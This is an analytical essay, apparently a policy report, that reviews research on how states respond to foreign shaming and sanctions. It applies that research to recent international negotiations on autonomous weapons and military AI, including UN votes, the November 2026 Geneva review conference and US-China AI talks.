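*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman 2023) argues that governments are more willing to shame rivals than friends. Condemning a rival carries little risk and may damage its reputation, which is useful even if the rival doesn't change its behavior. Condemning a friend puts trade, military cooperation or diplomatic support at risk. Because the target understands this, it can dismiss a rival's charge as propaganda, and its leader may win support at home by defying it. Criticism from a friend is probably sincere, and ignoring it may harm a relationship the target values. Terman told UChicago News that shaming is therefore "most common in situations where it is least likely to be helpful".

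A great power can make its friends even more reluctant to criticize it. Terman writes in Public Seminar that many Muslim countries have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uyghurs for fear of retaliation.

Her main statistical evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member has its human rights record reviewed by the others every few years. The reviewing governments make recommendations, and the state under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and graded them by how much they demanded. States accepted 96 percent of those that offered praise or asked for almost nothing, 84 percent of those that made a general request, and 56 percent of those that called for a definite change in behaviour.

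States asked for less when they reviewed friendly states. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, 64 states spoke, and more than 50 of them used their time to congratulate it. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, Tunisians overthrew their president. Still, friendly states did sometimes press for more, and military allies made 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind.

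Terman and Voeten then compared recommendations that were on the same sort of issue and about equally demanding, and adjusted for lasting differences between countries. The table shows how many percentage points each tie added to the chance that a state would accept a recommendation.

| Tie between critic and target | All recommendations | Most demanding only |
|---|---|---|
| More similar UN voting record (by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ) | 6 | 8 |
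| Critic supplies the target with arms | 5 | 6 |
| Military alliance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Critic gives the target aid | Inconsistent | No clear effect |

These effects are modest, and the topic of the recommendation mattered more. Among the most demanding recommendations, states were 16 points more likely than usual to accept those about women, children and trafficking, and at least 12 points less likely to accept those about migration.

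Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out. UPR Info, the organisation that collected the data, estimated that within about two and a half years states had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of the others. But governments probably accept recommendations they already intend to carry out. Friendly states may also find out in private what the target is willing to accept, which would make their criticism look more persuasive than it is.

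It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from reputation. Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a state listens to its friends because it does not want to lose their weapons, aid or diplomatic support. That is largely fear of material loss, even if those friends have made no threat.

The review data show that rivals persuade less, but not that their criticism makes conduct worse. For evidence of backlash, Terman relies on case studies and survey experiments. Her best-known case is Uganda, where a bill introduced in 2009 proposed harsh punishments for homosexuality, including death in some versions. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans saw this as bullying, and parliament passed the bill. President Museveni signed it in front of the world's press, according to *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview with Terman published by CISAC, Stanford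 University's security research centre. The constitutional court then struck the law down on procedural grounds, so Museveni did not have to back down openly.

The critics in this case were donors, not rivals, so the relationship alone cannot explain the defiance. Terman adds a second condition, that both sides must accept the rule in question. Most arms control disputes meet this condition. China denies testing nuclear weapons in secret and Russia denies poisoning people with nerve agents, but neither defends such conduct.

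Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun report in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) that states are less willing to criticise their partners on issues that are sensitive for the target. According to Terman, rivals tend to choose issues that threaten a regime's status and legitimacy. A secret weapons programme is extremely sensitive, so an accused state's partners are especially unlikely to raise it.

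An earlier statistical study, Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments often improved political rights after public criticism but rarely reduced killings and torture. They may have made visible reforms while continuing the violence that protected their power. China likewise avoided creating more space debris after its 2007 anti-satellite test but kept developing the weapons.

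Condemnation can also cost a country money, even when its critics announced no financial penalty. In a 2009 study, James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that the World Bank and other multilateral lenders reduced their loans to countries that the UN's former human rights commission had condemned. Individual donor governments generally did not cut their aid. Losing loans matters much less to a great power than to a poor borrower.

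### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known figures on how often sanctions succeed in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from one to four on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. The 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases, and the 2007 edition put the success rate at 34 percent of 204 cases. About half of the attempts to win modest policy changes succeeded, compared with 31 percent of attempts to weaken a country's military power and 21 percent of attempts to stop a military adventure.

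Robert Pape disputed these figures in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He accepted only five of the 40 successes, which would reduce the success rate to under 5 percent. He argued that the use or threat of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge.

Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, so it makes little sense to count only the cases where nothing else contributed. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Elliott and her co-authors asked whether sanctions help. An accuser in an arms control dispute usually needs to know whether sanctions help, but Pape's objection that some targets never conceded applies to both questions.

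Lists of imposed sanctions can also leave out threats that worked. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines American laws of the 1970s that threatened to cut off countries seeking nuclear weapons. He finds that countries dependent on the United States mostly stopped launching nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead and were later sanctioned had the least to lose. Studies of shaming also miss cases in which the threat alone was enough.

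Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) concludes that governments impose sanctions most readily on adversaries, who concede least. This resembles Terman's conclusion about shaming. An adversary expects more disputes, so it worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. An ally has less reason to worry and concedes more.

None of these statistics is much of a guide to how great powers respond. In most of the cases Hufbauer and his colleagues studied, the sanctioning country's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's. China now has the world's second-largest economy and can retaliate. Great powers have occasionally yielded on limited matters, such as rocket technology and some missile sales, but Russia kept Crimea despite years of sanctions. There are too few cases involving great powers to calculate a useful success rate.

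### Why human rights results may not carry over

Other states lose little when a government jails its critics, so they can complain or stay silent as it suits them. A banned missile threatens neighbouring states, which gives them their own reasons to respond. An arms control violation should therefore bring a stronger reaction than a human rights violation, but much of that reaction will be military or economic.

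A rival's opinion may also matter more in arms control than in the human rights reviews, where a state can reject an adversary's recommendation and lose nothing. The adversary in a nuclear treaty is the other party, and it can refuse to sign the next agreement or leave the current one. Moscow gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because Washington, its main rival, insisted on it and could withhold START. Terman's finding that targets discount their rivals should hold best where the accused state wants nothing from the accuser.

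The facts are also usually harder to establish in arms control than in human rights. Terman and Voeten note that the UN reviews rarely reveal previously unknown abuses, whereas an arms control accuser may have to convince others that a test took place or that a laboratory exists. Victims, lawyers and local campaigners can use foreign criticism to press their own government over human rights, but few people in China or Russia are in a position to campaign against a secret weapons programme.

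Backlash could be weaker in arms control than in the Ugandan dispute, because an argument over a missile's range does not touch people's beliefs about family or religion. It could also be stronger, because the argument concerns national defence, and many people see foreign limits on their country's weapons as an attempt to keep it weak.

### How people react when their own country is accused

Survey experiments can show whether a leader would lose support at home by backing down. Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, studied how Chinese citizens react when their government makes a threat or commitment abroad and does not follow through. They surveyed 5,375 adults, according to their 2018 draft, and found substantial disapproval among citizens who worried about damage to China's international reputation.

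That concern could help an accuser by giving leaders a reason to keep their promises, or hinder one by giving leaders a reason not to back down once they have publicly refused a demand. The experiments were not about a treaty violation, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger after an accusation.

Chinese leaders seem to have some flexibility. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two experiments on territorial disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they liked tough, vague statements even when the government didn't act on them. They were also more content with restraint if the government presented it as a way to succeed later.

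In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways a Chinese leader could justify a retreat. Chinese participants read about an imaginary crisis with Japan over disputed islands in which their leader made a threat and did not carry it out. They objected less if he appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepted mediation by the United Nations or pointed to the economic cost of conflict. An American military threat made the retreat harder to justify. An accuser can therefore make it easier for China to back down by letting it yield to an international body or to its own principles, as it did in 1996 when it said it was answering the appeal of non-nuclear states. A territorial crisis arouses stronger feelings than a dispute over seismic sensors, so leaders may have even more freedom to back down in arms control.

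In arms control, the problem is more often a government that promises restraint and then does the opposite than one that fails to carry out a threat. Han and Fu note in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* that earlier research on China had concentrated on unfulfilled threats. They designed an experiment with eight versions of a territorial dispute to study broken promises as well.

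In other experiments, researchers tell people about foreign criticism and then ask what they think of their government. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026) reviews this research and reports mixed results. In some studies, people became more critical of their government's conduct and more likely to want reform. In others, in countries including China and Israel, they became more supportive of the government or of the criticized policy.

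His own experiment raises doubts about how much of this backlash would happen outside a survey. Earlier researchers had shown the criticism to randomly chosen people, regardless of whether they wanted to read it. Gruffydd-Jones first asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about hostile American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. Those who said yes tended to be less nationalist, and reading the story had little effect on them. Those who would have avoided it became more positive about their government and country after reading it, but hardly changed their opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19.

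So a backlash needs wide publicity, and in China the state has a lot of control over that. It can censor a foreign accusation, so that only determined readers find it, or publicise it widely. The nationalist tabloid *Global Times* has published more than a hundred stories on American criticism of China's human rights in twenty years. Public anger at an accusation may therefore reflect Beijing's choice of what to publicise more than how people would have reacted on their own.

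The closest evidence from Russia concerns sanctions. Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019) uses two surveys taken there after the annexation of Crimea. Telling respondents about the sanctions did not make them rally around their government, and some groups became less supportive. It also lowered respondents' opinion of the countries that had imposed the sanctions. The annexation, which was the reason for the sanctions, affected their answers more than the sanctions did. Most Russians approved of the annexation, so foreign governments could hardly embarrass Putin at home by mentioning it.

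These experiments do not establish that the Chinese public is more defiant than the Russian one, because Gruffydd-Jones tested criticism and Frye tested sanctions. Russians also knew about the sanctions before the survey, so a reminder could have little effect. In addition, Frye's surveys took place before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, after which Russia made it a crime to discredit the army.

Americans react to shaming too. In 2022 Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz published experiments on the Paris climate agreement, which relies on social pressure because it has no penalties. Foreign criticism increased Americans' support for compliance. It worked best when the United States had partly kept its promise, and less well when it had done nothing. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. This does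 not fit Terman's theory well, though her theory is mainly about governments, which have more to lose from a quarrel with an ally.

*Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, by Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin, tested how Brazilians respond to foreign criticism over the climate. Those strongly attached to their country were more likely to reject the criticism, whoever made it, but few of them wanted their government to lash out at the critics.

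Experiments on arms control remain rare. In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about their own government breaking international rules on chemical weapons, torture and trade. The government could apologise and recommit itself to the rules, shift the blame, or attack the rules. Each response recovered some of the support the government had lost, but none recovered all of it. People who valued international cooperation preferred different responses from people who distrusted it, so a leader whose supporters dislike treaties may gain by responding to a violation with confrontation.

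### How well an accused government can defend itself abroad

The accused government also has to answer foreign audiences, who may push their own leaders to punish it. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) divides its possible defences into three: denying the facts, attacking the validity of the law or of the body that enforces it, and claiming that special circumstances mean the law does not apply.

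Russia has used all three: it denied the Salisbury poisoning, complained about the INF Treaty itself and cited the war in Ukraine as its reason for refusing New START inspections.

To compare the defences, Morse and Pratt surveyed about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Participants read about an unnamed country whose troops may have invaded a neighbour, and about another that had jailed members of the opposition. In each story, the government either declined to comment or used one of the three defences. Some participants then read a reply from a UN expert body. All participants said how strongly they would support measures such as public condemnation and economic penalties. The table shows the results for both stories together, compared with declining to comment. The wording of the defences comes from the invasion story.

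| Defence | Government's claim in the invasion story | Effect on support for punishment | Effect of a UN reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying the facts | Separatists in the other country carried out the attack | Down by 0.16 | Restored it fully |
| Attacking the law | Limits on the use of force are obsolete | No clear change | No clear change |
| Claiming an exception | It had to defend itself against a state that harbours terrorists | Down by 0.28 | Restored about a third |

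The reduction of 0.16 is a fifth of a standard deviation. Claiming an exception took only one sentence, yet its effect was about 50 percent larger than that of the country's past record of obeying or breaking international law. A denial made participants less sure that the government was guilty, while a claimed exception made its conduct seem less outrageous. That may be why the UN could answer denials better than claimed exceptions, since it can supply evidence about an event more easily than it can change a moral judgement. Telling participants that critics had accused the UN of bias did not significantly weaken its replies.

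In arms control, it is hard to find an organisation that can supply such a reply. The UN body in the experiment had physical evidence and eyewitnesses. But the test ban organisation could not say what caused the signal from Lop Nur in June 2020, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A denial that inspectors could have refuted may therefore go unrefuted. Even a good inspectorate will struggle to answer a state that admits the act but argues that its security required it.

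Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, and found a similar pattern overall. Officials from richer countries such as Britain and Canada responded to claimed exceptions but not to denials, while those from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria did the opposite. These differences were not statistically significant, but if they are real, a denial from Beijing or Moscow may work on non-aligned governments, many of which want proof before they will consider punishment. Only 2 percent of the officials contacted took part, and more than half of the participants were American.

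Accused governments can also defend themselves by accusing the accuser, a tactic Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024). In their experiments, Americans read about their government's criticism of another country and that country's reply that the United States had done the same. The reply reduced support for the criticism and for punishing the country, especially when the American misdeed was recent and similar to the original charge. Replies from hostile countries were about as effective as those from friendly ones, and American rebuttals often failed to restore support.

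The accuser's own record affects what an accusation can achieve. China's counter-accusation over nuclear testing in 2026 was the kind that Chow and Levin found effective, because Trump had recently spoken of resuming American tests. But in two other American experiments, with 6,739 participants, China and Israel lost support when human rights groups criticised them, and accusing the critics of racism recovered only some of that support.

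An accusation can also change opinion in the country that makes it. In another American experiment, people who learned that Washington had criticised a foreign human rights violator thought better of their own government, but also became slightly more willing to accept violations at home. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Publicising a rival's breach could therefore make the accuser's own public less supportive of restraint. Carnegie and Carson's warning is similar but concerns the effect on other states.

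### What surveys cannot show

Everyone in a survey experiment is shown the accusation, but many Chinese and Russian citizens will never hear of one that their government ignores, or will hear of it only together with an official rebuttal. The measured effect therefore describes what could happen if the news reached the public, rather than what usually happens.

Survey respondents may also hide their views. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment, in which participants say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they agreed with the sensitive one. List experiments published in 2019 and 2024 suggest that direct questions overstate support for China's government or ruling party by roughly 25 percentage points. In Russia, Frye and colleagues found in 2015 that Putin's popularity was mostly genuine, but later list experiments gave lower and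 less certain figures.

Respondents' caution can distort a survey experiment if reading the accusation makes them more careful. Someone who has just read American criticism of the Chinese government may praise that government because the survey now feels like a test of loyalty, and a researcher would record this as backlash. Caution that was the same in both groups would not distort the comparison, because it would raise support equally among those who read the accusation and those who did not.

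The experiments also measure opinion within minutes, usually after participants read one short text about an invented or distant event. A real accusation may last for years, with new evidence, sanctions and replies.

Finally, leaders may not care about these opinions, although even China's leaders cannot ignore them entirely. *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, a working paper from the research group AidData, cites studies in which the Chinese government responded to public attitudes on both foreign and domestic policy. But responding to existing complaints is different from giving up a weapon that most people have never heard of. A few officials make the decisions about secret programmes, and no researcher has been able to survey them. The 285 officials in Morse and Pratt's sample were judging a government other than their own.

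## The record of AI negotiations so far

No treaty yet deals specifically with military artificial intelligence, so nobody can accuse China, Russia or the United States of breaking one. But all three have had to vote on proposed rules and decide whether to sign declarations, often when a large majority of states wanted stronger commitments than they did. A government that fears isolation or wants to look responsible is likely to accept wording it dislikes in some of these cases.

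### Votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets using its own sensors, without a person approving each strike. Any CCW member can block a text, but the UN General Assembly decides by majority and has voted on these weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the results in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly.

| Year | Purpose of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
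|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collect governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | Hold consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiate rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

Russia has opposed the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons every time, accepting isolation. The United States voted yes under Biden and no under Trump, and in 2026 only Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined Washington and Moscow, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The resolutions had become more demanding, but the change of government probably mattered more to the American switch, as it did with American landmine policy. In late 2025 the Trump administration also opposed a general resolution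 on military AI that its predecessor had supported. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the vote as 166 to 5. Washington and Moscow also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

China has never voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and it abstained in at least three of the four years, including 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by The Straits Times, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined them very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill without distinguishing between targets, and that learn on their own to go beyond what their makers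 intended. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving up anything it plans to build.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 could have started negotiations on a binding protocol. Fifty states, led by Ireland and including Brazil, France and Germany, had asked for this on 22 October. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft the same year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. Campaigners also wanted a one-year negotiation. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that after more than a decade of talks, the experts' final report already contained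 the elements of a treaty.

Russia and the United States had weakened that report in September. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, their delegations spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

On the Monday, Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and campaign groups. This stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, so its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, had to continue in closed informal talks. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. If they were right, Russia cared somewhat about what others said, but responded by keeping the critics out. The exclusions also angered Egypt, whose delegation shouted at the president on the last day over the treatment of states outside the convention, according to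 Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which relays the Guardian's account.

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. The United States suggested five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the text. Løvold works for a fund that promotes international law, and he clearly favours a treaty. The table shows the central phrase in the drafts he describes.

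| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
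| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and also to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations. That may have been true, or a convenient way to refuse without arguing the point. The majority kept making concessions because the consensus rule left it no other way to get a decision. The report that the conference adopted, shortly before five in the morning, contained neither phrase.

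The American role is harder to judge. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both weakened the draft and both got what they wanted. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everybody could accept. Both accounts can be correct. Once Russia had weakened the text to "elaborate", the United States could agree to it without giving anything up, and it avoided most of the blame. Nobody found out whether the United States would have blocked "negotiate" on its own.

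China benefited in the same way. The Guardian's account lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, along with Ukraine, Iran and European states. Three or four weeks earlier, China had abstained on the resolution calling for negotiations. Neither Løvold nor the Guardian's account mentions any Chinese effort to weaken the draft or persuade Russia to change its position. This fits China's habit in earlier UN votes of letting Russia lead the opposition. Expressing openness was also safe for China because Russia was certain to object.

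In the same list of positions, Britain, France and Germany prefer a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate. France was seeking support during the week for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain why reporters placed it on both sides.

### What the mandate is worth

Anews reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and that Thöni agreed. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument, which could become a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal status. Nakamitsu conceded that the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but she said one was still possible.

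The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the agreement empty and said it would drag out discussions for years. Løvold objected that Russia or the United States could at any point stop the group from moving towards binding rules, because it must work by consensus.

Under the old mandate, in place since 2023, the experts were only to consider and formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. Under the new one, they are to elaborate the instrument itself. That is a small step forward, and diplomats who have spent more than ten years on the subject may be right to value it. But the veto remains, and after the September report there is little reason to expect the experts to agree on anything strict.

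Russia could have refused even this weak text. Perhaps it didn't want to be the only country preventing the conference from agreeing on anything. If so, isolation had a modest effect. Russia also had a strategic reason to let the text through. If the CCW had failed completely, the majority might have taken the subject to a forum where Russia has no veto, whereas two more years of expert meetings will keep many of those governments in Geneva.

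### Declarations on military AI

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The resulting declarations are not binding, so a government can sign them to improve its image without having to change its policies.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
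| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | No | No | Not invited |

The Hague text called in general terms for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the document. The United States had meanwhile issued its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries joined, though China and Russia did not.

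The organisers of the 2026 summit did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine (Just Security, 2026), so CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* is misleading when it lists Russia with China, Israel and the United States among the powers that refused to sign. Russia has been frank about its views. In a UN debate in May 2023, one of its diplomats said that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

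Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, explained the reluctance to sign as a prisoner's dilemma. As Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* summarises it, every country would like responsible limits, but none wants to restrict its own forces in a way that a less scrupulous enemy could exploit. This is a good reason to refuse a binding treaty, but it explains less about refusing a voluntary text, which a signatory could ignore in wartime. China and the United States may have feared that critics would later quote the declaration back at them, which would mean they cared enough about their reputation for compliance to avoid making the promise. Or they may just have disliked the forum. Either way, their refusal seems to have made it easier for smaller countries to hold back too, so the great powers never faced the isolation that was supposed to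 put pressure on them.

Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027. This choice of host will be more awkward for China, which cannot easily dismiss an African country as an American ally.

The United Nations also held talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants wanted humans, not machines, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting systems to simple exchanges of information, but reached no consensus.

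### China's proposals for civilian AI

China has been much more active on civilian AI. On 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, opposes technological monopolies and calls for a larger voice for developing countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, without a vote and with American support. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

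This is what Larson and Shevchenko call a creative strategy. China's claim to speak for developing countries has some basis, since more than 140 governments co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. American policy has made it easier for China to play this role. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle the technology, while Xi urged cooperation on safety.

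The proposals also suit China well. Its companies would gain from looser chip controls and from customers in Africa and Asia who build on Chinese models. China has more support at the United Nations than in the smaller groups where the United States and its allies write rules. The initiative also would not let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

China has signed some international statements on civilian AI and not others. Britain invited it to the Bletchley summit in November 2023 over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, which promised work on thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025 it signed a broad declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign.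 Attending Bletchley gave China recognition as a leading AI power, which may have mattered more to it than the declaration's text.

China's votes on autonomous weapons are a better test of its claim to speak for developing countries, because those countries are asking for something that could restrict the Chinese army. Most of them have supported the resolutions on these weapons, while China has mostly abstained.

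### The United States and China

The United States and China reached their clearest agreement on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that month. No sanctions or trade benefits are known to have depended on China's response, so this is an unusually clear case in which concern for reputation could have influenced its decision.

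But the promise required little of China. Its leaders have always kept tight control over their nuclear weapons and are unlikely to want a machine to decide for them. The promise does not restrict AI in early warning or in planning attacks, and no outsider can check whether China keeps it. Russia never made the same promise. It is thought to maintain a partly automatic Soviet-era system for ordering a nuclear launch if an attack kills its leaders, so the promise might have been harder for Moscow to make.

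Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. The same package included tariff reductions and a trade council, so crediting the agreement to either side's concern for its image would be a mistake.

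The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides would use his term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry kept using "AI", said it respected the American wording, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. This careful answer avoided embarrassing Trump right after a successful visit without letting Washington rename the subject for everyone else.

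More important gaps remained. The American fact sheet did not define an incident, and on 17 November public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides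 to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and both governments may count this as the exchange they promised. Neither government is known to have announced a separate meeting of officials or published results from one.

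The summit produced one reported understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese version was broader and weaker. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. In 2024 both governments published the same promise, but this time only an American official has said that China made one.

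Even Bessent's version leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because a human can be "involved" by choosing an area for drones to search, and someone would have to decide which actions count as major. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulations, but the Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September. In Geneva that same week, American diplomats cited the two presidents' discussion of human control while declining to commit to a binding treaty. An informal understanding can therefore help a government resist a stricter rule, because the government can say that the problem is already being dealt with.

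### Leverage or cheap words?

The argument that China's concern for its image gives others leverage starts from its reluctance to refuse proposals publicly. China did not join the United States and Russia in voting against negotiations on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no known reward or threat attached, after three other nuclear powers had done so. It also repeatedly tells developing countries that it is the responsible power in AI, which gives them a standard to hold it to. Because China has publicly endorsed human control, it would have to explain itself if someone found a Chinese weapon that operates without it, while Russia could answer that it never shared the priority.

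The sceptical view is that China has signed texts that were vague or called for something it already did, and held back when they became more specific. It endorsed the general declaration in The Hague but not the more detailed one in Seoul. It supported a ban on weapons that hardly anyone would build. On this view, China abstains because that is the easiest way to avoid both a commitment and a quarrel.

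The evidence so far favours the sceptics. China has accepted no AI commitment that would clearly force it to change a military programme, whereas over nuclear testing in 1996 it gave up something its weapons scientists wanted. But the difference is partly due to circumstances. China was isolated over testing, while in the AI talks Russia or the United States has always resisted alongside it or taken the lead, so nobody has seen what it would do alone. A negotiator could learn more by first getting Washington to accept a specific text, with most of Africa and Southeast Asia already in favour, and then waiting for China's answer.

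Commitments that are easy to keep now may also become harder to keep. China gives up little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as long as its leaders trust their officers more than their software. If faster missiles one day leave only minutes to decide, the promise could become inconvenient, and observers would then learn more about China from its breaking the promise than they learn now from its keeping it.

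The United States has also been selective about which texts it supports. It supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons while they called only for opinions and consultations. In February 2026, it and China both endorsed a general declaration on trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi.

### A treaty without the great powers

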